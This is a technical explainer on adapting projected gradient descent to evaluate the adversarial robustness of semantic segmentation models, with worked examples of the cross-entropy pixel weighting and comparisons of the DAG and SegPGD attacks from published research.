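# Adapting projected gradient descent to attack semantic segmentation models

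## What a segmentation model predicts and what the attack tries to change

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving systems and medical image analysis rely on neural networks that do this. As with other networks that process images, a calculated change to the image's colours, often too small for a person to see, can make their output wrong over most of the image. An image with such a change is an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds the change is an adversarial attack. Engineers attack their own models to learn how much disturbance the models withstand. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), designed for classifiers, which are networks that give one label to a whole image. A segmentation model labels a hundred thousand pixels or more at once, and PGD needs several changes to test such a model properly.

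### Logits, classes and scores

For each pixel the network returns K numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits u_1, …, u_K of a pixel into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(u_k) / (exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_K))

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is also the one with the largest logit. For example, if a pixel has three possible classes, road, pavement and car, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network labels the pixel as road. If the pixel does show road, 0.67 is its true-class probability, p_y. An attacker who wants a wrong label only needs another class to overtake road, which doesn't require p_y to be near zero. No other class can overtake road while p_y is above 1/2. With three classes, one must have done so once p_y is below 1/3, so lowering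 p_y further doesn't affect whether the pixel is mislabelled.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted class is correct. Many evaluations exclude background pixels, which belong to none of the listed classes. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) argue that a realistic attacker would target those pixels too, and they train and test with background as an additional class.

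The more usual score is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). For a class s, the evaluator counts the true positives TP (pixels of class s that carry the label s), the false positives FP (pixels of other classes that carry it) and the false negatives FN (pixels of class s that carry some other label). Then

IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s)

and mIoU is the average of this value over the classes. Suppose a test set has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, and a network labels everything as road. Its pixel accuracy is 90%. The IoU is 90/100 for road and zero for pedestrian, so the mIoU is 45%. A rare class counts for as much as a common one, and the two scores can therefore lie far apart on real data too: one model that Croce and colleagues trained labels 70.5% of pixels correctly and has an mIoU of 31.7%. The counts normally run over all test images together, not image by image, which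 makes mIoU awkward to attack directly.

### Datasets and model families

Most of the experiments use one of three labelled image datasets. Pascal VOC contains photographs from the internet, with 21 classes including background. Cityscapes contains road scenes from cameras mounted on cars, with 19 classes. ADE20K is harder, with 151 classes including background. Croce and colleagues use crops of 473 by 473 pixels for Pascal VOC, which require 223,729 pixel predictions per image, and 512 by 512 for ADE20K, which require 262,144.

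A segmentation network usually has a backbone, which is a repurposed image classifier, and a decoder that turns the backbone's features into a map of classes. The fully convolutional network (FCN) and the DeepLab family are the older designs. The multiscale form of DeepLab v2 processes the image at three resolutions and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. PSPNet adds a specialised pooling stage, usually on a ResNet-50 backbone. UPerNet is mostly paired with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional backbone, and Segmenter with ViT-S, a small transformer. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) still tests PSPNet, UPerNet and Segmenter on these same datasets, so readers can compare attacks from different years on similar models.

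### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. Here the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, whose colour values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual limit is the l-infinity bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which lets each of the three colour values of every pixel move up or down by at most the radius ε. A radius of 8/255 is eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use. The perturbed values must also stay between 0 and 1. An unprotected network fails well below that 8/255 radius. At 1/255, the strongest attack of Croce and colleagues reduced the pixel accuracy of a normally trained UPerNet on Pascal VOC from 93.4% to 4.9%.

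The attacker's goal is also part of the threat model. An untargeted attack tries to make the model mislabel as many pixels as possible, with any wrong class. A targeted attack tries to make it output a particular false segmentation map. For example, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes how Metzen and colleagues attacked road scenes to remove pedestrians from the output. According to *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Metzen's group used either a fixed target segmentation or one that adapts as the car's motion changes the scene. Robustness tests mostly use untargeted attacks, since any wrong label counts against the model.

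Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most send the model some queries, or knows something about its training data. White-box tests are useful even though a real attacker, such as someone trying to fool a car's camera, may not have the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the practical reason that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement of a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. It also invokes Kerckhoffs' principle, that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Secrecy rarely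 helps much anyway. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that in their experience defences that fall to white-box attacks tend to fall to black-box attacks too. If a defender still insists on some secrecy, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

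Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found that segmentation networks appeared markedly more robust when the attacked image was transformed, for example by resizing, before it reached the network. The gain was marginal once they built the transformation into the attack.

A model that withstands the worst perturbation within the limit also withstands attackers with less access to it, but a given white-box attack may not find that perturbation. In the conference version of their paper, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2018) attacked CRF-RNN, an FCN with a final conditional random field stage that encourages nearby pixels to take the same label. Perturbations computed on the plain FCN harmed CRF-RNN more than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself, so an attacker with less access to the full model would have done better. This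 is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients guide the attack poorly and the model looks more robust than it is.

### The PGD update, symbol by symbol

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a maximisation problem: among all perturbations within the limit, find the one that gives the highest loss. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network's output for image x fits the correct labels y. For segmentation the plain choice is the cross-entropy at each pixel, −log p_y, averaged over all N pixels. PGD begins at a random point within the limit,

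x₀ = x + r, with every entry of r drawn evenly from the range −ε to +ε,

and then repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = clip( Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ) ).

The innermost part, the gradient ∇L(xₜ, y), gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero), and the step size α sets how far each value moves. The projection Π, which gives the method its name, moves any value more than ε from the clean image back to the nearest allowed value. The outer clip keeps every value between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, y contains the labels the attacker wants, and the plus sign before α becomes a minus because the goal is now to reduce the loss.

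For example, one colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, might be 250 in the clean image, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 4. A random start of +4.5 moves it to 254.5. If its gradient is +0.00004, the sign is +1 and the step raises the value to 258.5. The projection lowers it to 258, the highest value within the radius, and the clip then lowers it to 255, the highest valid colour value. With a negative gradient, the step would have lowered the value to 250.5, and neither correction would have applied. The attack updates all 671,187 colour values of a 473-by-473 image this way at once, then passes the updated image through the network to compute the next gradient.

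A single step of size ε from the clean image, with no random start, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack. Mądry and colleagues tested the repeated version, PGD, by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. Based on this, they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. However, their networks classified small images, assigning one label to each.

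A gradient of 4 in the worked example would have produced the same update as 0.00004. Multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant multiplies every gradient by that constant and changes no signs. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) make the same observation about their own attack in *SegPGD*. Under the sign update, summing the per-pixel losses therefore gives the same attack as averaging them.

The relative weights of the pixels can change whether the attack raises or lowers a colour value. The gradient at that value is a sum of contributions from many output pixels, because each prediction depends on a wide area of the image. Suppose a pixel that is already misclassified contributes +3 and one that is still correct contributes −1. The sum is +2, so the attack raises the colour value, which makes the wrong pixel more wrong and helps the correct one stay correct. If the first pixel has a weight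 of 0.2, the sum becomes −0.4, and the attack lowers the value, which pushes the correct pixel towards a wrong prediction.

This also bears on the CRF result. Arnab and colleagues attribute it to confidence, because confident predictions produce small gradients and CRF-RNN gives its top class a mean probability of 99.1%, against 95.2% for the plain FCN. But if all gradients had shrunk by the same factor, FGSM would have taken the same step, unless the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The likelier cause seems to be that the gradients shrank unevenly, so the confidently correct pixels dropped almost entirely out of the sum.

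### One perturbation for a hundred thousand decisions

To attack a classifier, the attacker has to flip one decision and can change all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels to do so. A segmentation model makes a decision for every pixel, which leaves about three colour values per decision, and each value can affect the labels of several pixels. The attacker must find a single perturbation that works for all the pixels at once, even when flipping different pixels' labels requires changing the same colour value in opposite directions. Croce and colleagues write that the attack must flip 100,000 or more decisions per image, ideally in only a few iterations, and they consider this a much harder optimisation problem than the one PGD was designed for.

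The loss is also a poorer measure of an attack's success in segmentation than in classification. Gu and colleagues point out that for a classifier, a higher loss makes a wrong label more likely, which is all the attacker wants. In segmentation, the average loss can keep rising while the number of misclassified pixels barely changes, because the increase may come entirely from pixels the attack has already flipped. They therefore track the share of misclassified pixels during the attack rather than relying on the loss alone.

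### The first attacks, and a belief about robustness

The first attacks on segmentation took their methods from classification. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated every pixel as a separate target and ran up to 200 iterations on a joint loss. This lowered the mIoU of an FCN on Pascal VOC from 65.49% to 4.09%. When they randomly permuted the same perturbations before adding them to the images, the mIoU was 65.47%, so the damage came almost entirely from how the changes were arranged rather than from their size alone.

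Arnab and colleagues compared eight architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. They used FGSM and its iterative form, each in an untargeted version and a version that targeted the least likely class, with cross-entropy at every pixel as the loss. The step size was one colour level. They set the number of iterations by a rule from work on classifiers, the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε rounded up, where ε is the perturbation radius in colour levels. This gives ten iterations at a radius of 8, whereas Croce and colleagues and Matyasko and colleagues both allow 300. Arnab and colleagues scored each model by its IoU ratio, the IoU on attacked images divided by the IoU on clean ones, to avoid favouring models that were more accurate to begin with.

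Even perturbations with a radius of a quarter of a colour level, which usually disappear when a file rounds its values to whole numbers, reduced every model's IoU by at least 9% of its original value. Networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) were more robust than VGG networks, which are plain chains of layers. Multiscale DeepLab v2 was more robust than PSPNet, although PSPNet was the most accurate on clean images. On Cityscapes, at large radii, single-step attacks appeared to do more damage than iterative ones. An iterative attack searches more of the allowed set and should do at least as much damage, so the likely explanation is that it stopped far from the worst perturbation.

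Matyasko and colleagues say these early methods created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers, and they cite Arnab and colleagues for this. The cited paper gives that reading little support. Arnab and colleagues use "inherent robustness" to compare segmentation networks with one another, and they recommend DeepLab v2 over the rest for safety-critical use. Their iterative white-box attack at radius 8 left two FCN models with IoU ratios of 15.2% and 26.4%, so neither model was robust to it. Gu and colleagues describe a narrower belief, that segmentation models resist black-box attacks, because perturbations made on one network or at one image scale had done little harm on other networks or at other scales. This belief fits the early results better, though Gu and colleagues note that later work on transferable perturbations overturned it.

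Early white-box attacks were strong enough to show that unprotected segmentation models were vulnerable, but too weak against models trained on adversarial examples. These models had appeared robust in earlier tests, which used settings much like those for classifiers. When Gu and colleagues ran the attack for 100 iterations, the mIoU of an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes fell to nearly zero. They attribute the need for so many iterations to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can come mostly from pixels that are already misclassified.

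## Why summed cross-entropy makes a weak attack

Pixels that the model already misclassifies contribute heavily to the gradient, and so to the direction of each PGD step, because of the derivative of the cross-entropy loss.

### Splitting the gradient by pixel

The total loss is a sum over output pixels, and the image affects each pixel's loss only through that pixel's K logits. By the chain rule, as Croce and colleagues write it, the gradient with respect to the image x is

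∇ₓ Σ_a L(u_a, y_a) = Σ_a Σ_k (∂L/∂u_ak) · ∇ₓu_ak

where a runs over the pixels, k runs over the classes, and u_ak is the logit of class k at pixel a. The factor ∇ₓu_ak gives the rate at which that logit changes with each colour value. It depends on the network and the image, so the attacker has to take it as it is. The factor ∂L/∂u_ak gives the rate at which the loss changes with the logit. It depends on the loss function, which the attacker is free to choose, and it acts as a weight on the pixel's contribution.

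Croce and colleagues sum this weight over the classes and call the result the influence of pixel a. Taken literally, this definition doesn't work for cross-entropy, because the sum is zero at every pixel, as the derivation below shows. They then bound the length of the vector of K derivatives, which is the useful sense of "influence".

### The cross-entropy gradient and its bounds

For a single pixel, putting the softmax formula into −log p_y gives

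L = −u_y + log( exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_K) )

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to u_k is exp(u_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_k. The term −u_y adds −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. So

∂L/∂u_k = p_k − 1 for the true class, and p_k for every other class.

The earlier road pixel has probabilities of 0.67 for road, 0.24 for pavement and 0.09 for car. The derivatives of its loss with respect to the three logits are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. To raise the loss, the attack lowers the road logit and raises the other two, pavement more than car. The derivatives sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

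The squared length of this vector g is

‖g‖² = (1 − p_y)² + (the sum of p_k² over the wrong classes)

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all K − 1 of them are equal, which gives (1 − p_y)²/(K − 1). At the other end, no probability exceeds 1, so each square is at most the probability itself and the squares add up to at most 1 − p_y. These two facts give the bounds of Croce and colleagues:

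K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)

Both bounds are zero at p_y = 1 and rise as p_y falls. Croce and colleagues conclude that the most thoroughly misclassified pixels have the strongest influence.

The length of g doesn't have to rise just because both of its bounds do. With 21 classes, a pixel with p_y = 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 on a single wrong class has a squared length of 0.98. A pixel with p_y = 0.2 and the rest spread evenly over the twenty wrong classes has a squared length of only 0.67, although it is further from the correct answer. Such reversals are limited, because the squares of non-negative numbers add up to at most the square of their sum, which means ‖g‖² is at most 2(1 − p_y)². The length of g therefore lies between 1 and √2 (about 1.41) times 1 − p_y, however many classes there are. A pixel with a lower p_y can have a shorter g than another pixel only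 if their values of 1 − p_y are within that factor of each other.

With two classes, the length is exactly √2 · (1 − p_y). The factor √2 is the same for every pixel and doesn't affect signs, so 1 − p_y can serve as the influence.

### Three pixels

Suppose a model assigns one of two classes to each pixel in a three-pixel image. It is confident and correct at pixel A, barely correct at pixel B, and wrong at pixel C, which the attack has already flipped.

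| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability p_y | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3.91 |
| Influence, 1 − p_y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Share of total influence | 3.4% | 30.4% | 66.2% |

About 66% of the total influence comes from pixel C, which is already misclassified, so the attacker has nothing left to gain there. Pixel B has less than half of pixel C's influence, even though it would be easy to flip because its true-class logit leads by only 0.2, compared with 2.9 for pixel A. With two classes, a wrong pixel always has more influence than a correct one, because influence is 1 − p_y and p_y is below 1/2 only at wrong pixels. With more classes, 1 − p_y is still at least 1/2 at every wrong pixel, but it can be that high at a correct pixel too if the model is unsure among several classes.

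A flipped pixel's influence levels off near its maximum, whereas the attacker would want it to fade. If p_y at pixel C fell from 0.02 to 0.0001, the pixel's loss would more than double, but its influence would only rise from 0.98 to 0.9999. The imbalance also tends to grow as the attack succeeds, because more pixels are flipped. If 90% of an image's pixels were like pixel C and the other 10% like pixel B, the pixels still worth attacking would have about 5% of the total influence.

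All these shares measure influence at the logits only. A pixel's contribution to the gradient at a particular colour value also depends on how strongly its logits respond to that value. Suppose that raising one colour value by a small unit narrows the true class's lead by 1 at pixel B and widens it by 1 at pixel C. The contributions are +0.45 and −0.98, which add up to −0.53, so the attack lowers the value and makes pixel B harder to flip. If pixel B were three times as sensitive to that value, it would contribute +1.35, and the attack would raise the value instead. The derivation does not establish whether flipped pixels have more or less sensitive logits than the rest, so the share in the image gradient could be higher or lower than 66%, which describes only the weighting that the loss imposes.

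### Why the same loss works for classifiers

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the same derivatives for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. But a classifier makes one decision per image, so the loss has no competing terms from other pixels. With two classes, the factor 1 − p_y scales the whole gradient, which doesn't change PGD's step. Once the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded, and further steps on that image do no harm.

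When attacking classifiers, Croce and Hein found a weakness at the opposite end, where p_y is close to 1. All the derivatives are then close to zero, and rounding can make the gradient exactly zero, which leaves PGD without a direction. In their test on a published model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 iterations of PGD achieved little. Just dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

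In segmentation, a confident pixel can contribute almost nothing to the sum long before rounding has any effect. A pixel with p_y = 0.999 has an influence of 0.001, about a thousandth of pixel C's. Dividing the logits also helps here, but only partly. Dividing them by ten in the three-pixel example changes the shares to 28%, 33% and 39%. Larger divisors bring the shares closer to a third each, but the flipped pixel's share never drops below the other two.

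### Competition for a shared perturbation

Two papers on universal perturbations describe much the same problem. A universal perturbation is a single pattern meant to fool a classifier on many images, so fooling one image can come at the expense of another, as with pixels in segmentation. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi et al., 2018) points out that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so in the worst case a perturbation could send the average loss to infinity by fooling just one image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) describes a "winner-takes-all tendency" in which the perturbation causes very confident errors on some images and leaves others correctly classified, because that raises the loss more than a larger number of less confident errors would.

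The same argument applies to pixels. Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an image with two pixels and two classes. One gives both pixels a true-class probability p_y of 0.4, so both are wrong, and the summed cross-entropy is 1.83. The other gives them 0.01 and 0.9, so only one is wrong, but the sum is 4.71. An attack that perfectly maximised this sum would pick the second.

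The perturbation with the highest loss may not be the one with the most errors. Matyasko and colleagues list this problem alongside the unequal influence of the pixels as reasons why cross-entropy suits segmentation badly. Unequal influence sends the attack in poor directions, which further iterations may partly correct, but when the highest loss and the most errors come from different perturbations, further iterations can make the result worse. It is unclear how often this happens on real images, because nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network.

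Both 2018 papers cap the loss. Mummadi and colleagues set their cap at −log 0.2, or about 1.61, so the attack gains nothing by pushing p_y below 0.2. In the three-pixel example, pixel C is over the cap, so its gradient becomes zero. Pixel B then has 90% of the influence and pixel A has 10%.

### Rising loss, unchanged labels

Gu and colleagues track the problem during an attack by splitting the cross-entropy into two sums, one over the pixels that are still classified correctly and one over those already misclassified. They call the share of misclassified pixels the MisRatio, which equals one minus the pixel accuracy.

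The three pixels show how far loss and MisRatio can diverge. If the attack lowers p_y at pixel C from 0.02 to 0.001, the total loss rises by 3.0, but the MisRatio stays at one third. If it instead lowers p_y at pixel B from 0.55 to 0.45, the MisRatio doubles to two thirds, but the total loss rises by only 0.2, one fifteenth of the rise from the change at pixel C.

Gu and colleagues plotted the total loss, the parts of it that come from correctly and wrongly classified pixels, and the share of pixels still correct at each iteration of an attack. In their plot for an adversarially trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC, the wrong pixels account for most of the loss during PGD. Their own attack, SegPGD, gives the still-correct pixels more weight in the early iterations. With SegPGD, the wrong pixels account for a smaller part of the loss, and a larger share of pixels is misclassified after the same number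 of iterations.

The plot is direct evidence that the total loss measures progress poorly. It is weaker evidence about the gradient, because a pixel's share of the loss can be much larger than its share of the influence. In the three-pixel example, pixel C has 86% of the loss but 66% of the influence, and the difference would widen if its p_y fell further.

Plain PGD still makes small gains on correctly classified pixels, and these accumulate over many iterations. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on three-step PGD attacks, and its mIoU on Cityscapes under plain PGD fell to 28.8% after 10 iterations, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100.

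The divergence also affects which perturbed image to keep. Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD by Croce and Hein that adjusts its step size based on the progress of the loss, returns the highest-loss image it has found. This is sensible for a classifier, but with summed cross-entropy on a segmentation model, an earlier image may have had more wrong pixels. An evaluator should therefore also record the MisRatio at each iteration.

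### The cost in measured robustness

In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues compared plain cross-entropy with five versions that reweight each pixel by a fixed function of its p_y. Every attack used APGD with 300 iterations, one random start and the same schedule of radii, so only the loss differed. On Pascal VOC, their target was an adversarially trained UPerNet that labels 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean images. The table gives the pixel accuracy that remained after each attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

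| Radius | Cross-entropy | Best fixed reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| 8/255 | 77.4% | 73.1% |
| 12/255 | 52.4% | 31.5% |

At 12/255, an evaluator who relied on cross-entropy would report that more than half of the pixels withstand attack, when at most 31.5% do. The mIoU is also more than twice as high under cross-entropy, at 22.9% against 10.2%. Picking the best of five versions after seeing the results slightly overstates the benefit of reweighting, but even the weakest version left only 38.5% of pixels correct.

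The gap between the losses is negligible at 4/255 and large at 12/255, as expected if misclassified pixels dominate the summed cross-entropy. At 4/255, the smallest radius, the cross-entropy attack ends with about 11% of pixels misclassified, so there are few of them to dominate the sum. At 12/255, the largest, it ends with nearly half misclassified. An evaluator who compared the losses only at 4/255 could easily conclude that the choice of loss doesn't matter.

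Matyasko and colleagues also ranked cross-entropy against five attacks designed for segmentation, over 21 combinations of dataset, model and radius. It almost always came last, with an average rank of 5.95 out of 6 for pixel accuracy and 5.86 for mIoU. The UPerNet result at 12/255 was 53.1%, close to the earlier 52.4%. The problem also appears without adversarial training. On a normally trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC, at a radius of only 1/255, 300 iterations with cross-entropy left 13.2% of pixels correct, while the strongest of the other attacks left 0.1%.

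## Separating correct from misclassified pixels: DAG, SegPGD and masked cross-entropy

The simplest way to keep misclassified pixels from having too much influence is to check at every iteration whether each pixel is still classified correctly, and to give the misclassified ones less weight or none.

### DAG: dropping a pixel once it is wrong

The 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), already worked this way. Before it starts, DAG assigns each pixel a wrong class to aim for. It does this by shuffling the list of classes at random for each image, so that every pixel of a dog, for example, might have to become "train". The loss is then a difference of two logits,

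L = Σ (u_true − u_assigned), summed over the pixels that are still correct,

and DAG tries to lower it. Xie and colleagues call the pixels in this sum the active set and work it out afresh at each iteration. A pixel leaves the set as soon as any wrong class overtakes the true one, even if it isn't the assigned class.

The derivative of this loss is 1 for the true logit, −1 for the assigned one and 0 for the rest, whatever the probabilities are, so all active pixels have equal influence. In the three-pixel example, the confident pixel A and the barely correct pixel B each get half the influence, and the flipped pixel C gets none. The attack no longer wastes effort on C, but it puts as much into A, which is hard to flip, as into B, which is easy. Choosing the class at random can also make a pixel harder to flip. For example, the attack might push the road pixel from the softmax example towards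 car, although pavement would be easier to reach.

DAG also differs from PGD in its update, which divides the gradient by its largest entry, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the image on the 0 to 255 colour scale. The most affected colour value moves by half a level and the others by less. The attack stops when the active set is empty or after 200 iterations. DAG has no projection step to keep the perturbation within a fixed radius, so 200 iterations could in principle move a value by 100 levels. On Pascal VOC it needed 32 iterations on average for an FCN built on AlexNet and 54 for one built on VGG, and fewer than 1% of images still had active pixels after 200 iterations. Xie and colleagues did not try to change background pixels, which made the task easier.

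Complete success is much rarer on larger images. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) report in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that on Cityscapes DAG seldom empties the active set even after hundreds of iterations, and that its released code stops once 99% of the pixels are misclassified. They describe DAG as a greedy algorithm that adds up gradients until it meets its stopping condition and never tries to make the perturbation smaller. Their attack, ALMA prox, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify 99% of the pixels. On a normally trained DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, its median perturbation size was 0.24/255, against 6.30/255 for DAG. DAG was faster, with about 63 passes through the network per image compared with 500 for ALMA prox.

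ALMA prox also includes or excludes each pixel outright, but it excludes those furthest from being misclassified. It gradually excludes up to 1% of the pixels, because the attack can fail on that many and still succeed. In the one ablation that Rony and colleagues report, this had only a small effect.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen et al., 2017) uses a similar idea for targeted attacks. It sets a pixel's loss to zero once the network predicts the attacker's chosen class there with confidence above a threshold, because making that prediction more confident may prevent the attack from succeeding at another pixel.

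### SegPGD: a weight that changes during the attack

SegPGD keeps the flipped pixels in the sum but gives them less weight at first. Gu and colleagues begin, as in PGD, at a random point within the radius. For each iteration t out of a planned total T, the attack then does the following:

1. It runs the network on the current image and sorts the pixels into a correct group and a wrong group.
2. It sets λ = (t − 1)/(2T).
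3. It computes the loss (1 − λ) · L_correct + λ · L_wrong, where each L is the cross-entropy summed over one group and divided by the number of pixels in the whole image.
4. It takes the usual PGD step.

The attack sorts the pixels again at each iteration, so a pixel that returns to its correct label also returns to the group with the higher weight. Averaging within each group, instead of using the divisor in the third step, would change the attack. If 90% of the pixels were already wrong, it would increase the weight of each correct pixel relative to each wrong one by a further factor of nine.

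With T = 20, λ is 0 at step 1, 0.25 at step 11 and 0.475 at step 20. The sign step ignores the overall scale of the loss, so only λ/(1 − λ), the ratio of a wrong pixel's weight to a correct pixel's weight, affects the update. This ratio is 0 at step 1, 1/3 at step 11 and about 0.9 at step 20. The schedule stops just short of λ = 0.5, where the two groups would have equal weights and SegPGD would be plain PGD.

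Gu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic and an exponential schedule. With T = 20 the three compare as follows:

| Schedule | λ at iteration t | Step 1 | Step 11 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (t − 1)/(2T) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.475 |
| Logarithmic | ½ · log₂(1 + (t − 1)/T) | 0 | 0.292 | 0.482 |
| Exponential | ½ · (2^((t − 1)/T) − 1) | 0 | 0.207 | 0.466 |

They found all three schedules similarly effective and kept the linear one for its simplicity. This isn't surprising, since the other two never differ from the linear one by more than about 0.043. The result shows that small changes to the schedule are harmless, but not that the linear shape is particularly good.

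Since λ depends on the total number of iterations T, the attacker has to fix T in advance. At step 20 of a 100-iteration run, λ is only 0.095. Stopping that run at step 20 gives a different attack from a planned 20-iteration run, because the loss has so far put little weight on keeping misclassified pixels misclassified.

In the three-pixel example, the weights change the shares of influence at the logits like this:

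| Loss | Pixel A (p_y = 0.95) | Pixel B (p_y = 0.55) | Pixel C (p_y = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 3% | 30% | 66% |
| DAG | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| SegPGD, λ = 0 (masked cross-entropy) | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| SegPGD, λ = 0.25 | 6% | 54% | 40% |
| SegPGD, λ = 0.475 | 4% | 32% | 64% |

Halfway through, pixel B has more than half of the influence. By the last step, the shares are again almost the same as under plain cross-entropy.

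Gu and colleagues increase λ during the attack because, if the attack ignores the pixels it has flipped, some of them regain their correct labels within a few iterations. They expect a small constant λ to fail for much the same reason once most pixels are wrong. In an ablation, they compared the rising schedules with equal weights, with constant values of λ such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and with λ = 0 throughout, which they label "only-correct". The linear schedule lowered the mIoU further than these alternatives.

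The SegPGD paper also compares SegPGD with DAG and finds SegPGD stronger for the same number of passes through the network. But the comparison runs DAG inside PGD, with a limit on the perturbation's size, and keeps only DAG's rule of ignoring misclassified pixels. It therefore nearly repeats the ablation that uses only correctly classified pixels, and it doesn't show how the original DAG would have performed.

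### One step: SegFGSM

The same weighting works with the single-step attack FGSM, and Gu and colleagues call the result SegFGSM. With t = 1 and T = 1, the formula gives λ = 0, so only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. They write λ = 1 at one point, which would include only the misclassified pixels, but this is a slip because it contradicts both the formula and their description of the attack. Ignoring misclassified pixels is less risky here because they have little chance to become correct again in a single step.

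SegFGSM differs from FGSM only in the mask, so comparing the two shows the mask's effect. On four normally trained models, a PSPNet and a DeepLabV3 on each of Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, SegFGSM lowered the mIoU by 4.8 to 6.0 points more than FGSM did. For the PSPNet on Pascal VOC, the mIoU was 30.8% under SegFGSM and 36.8% under FGSM. On the adversarially trained versions of the same models, the difference was only 0.9 to 2.9 points.

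The mask helps even on the first step, when the only wrong pixels are the model's ordinary mistakes, because a few mistakes can outweigh many confident correct predictions. Suppose 5% of the pixels are wrong with an average influence of 0.8, and 95% are correct with an average of 0.02. The wrong pixels then have about two thirds of the total influence. If the model were less confident in its correct predictions, and those pixels had an average influence of 0.1, the wrong pixels would have only 30%. Lower confidence might therefore explain the smaller gain on adversarially trained models, though Gu and colleagues don't test this.

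A single attack step is not enough, even with a better loss. SegFGSM reduced the mIoU of the adversarially trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC to 54.0%, whereas ten iterations of plain PGD reduced it to 20.0%.

### Must SegPGD beat PGD at equal iterations?

Gu and colleagues argue, in what they call a convergence analysis, that SegPGD misclassifies more pixels than PGD in the same number of iterations. The argument is mostly about the first step, where λ = 0. They reason that pixels the model gets wrong on the clean image generally stay wrong after a small change, so SegPGD loses nothing by ignoring them. PGD's first step accounts for these pixels and so flips fewer of the others. For the later steps, they say only that SegPGD gives more weight to the correct pixels and can therefore flip more of them.

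This is a sensible heuristic, but even the claim about the first step can fail. Suppose one colour value affects 20 pixels like A, one like B and one like C, and raising it by a small unit narrows the true class's lead by 1 at B and at C but widens it by 1 at each of the 20. Under plain cross-entropy, the contributions are +0.45, +0.98 and 20 × −0.05, which sum to +0.43, so PGD raises the value and B moves towards a wrong label. SegPGD leaves out C, which changes the sum to −0.55, so it lowers the value. This moves B away from a wrong label and brings the 20 confident pixels slightly closer to a boundary that they are still far from crossing. PGD may well flip one more pixel than SegPGD here because it counts C.

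Such a coincidence is probably uncommon when each colour value affects many pixels, but a proof would have to rule it out or limit its effect. The analysis also doesn't bound the number of misclassified pixels after T steps. From the second step on, the two attacks perturb different images, so an advantage at one step may not carry over to the next.

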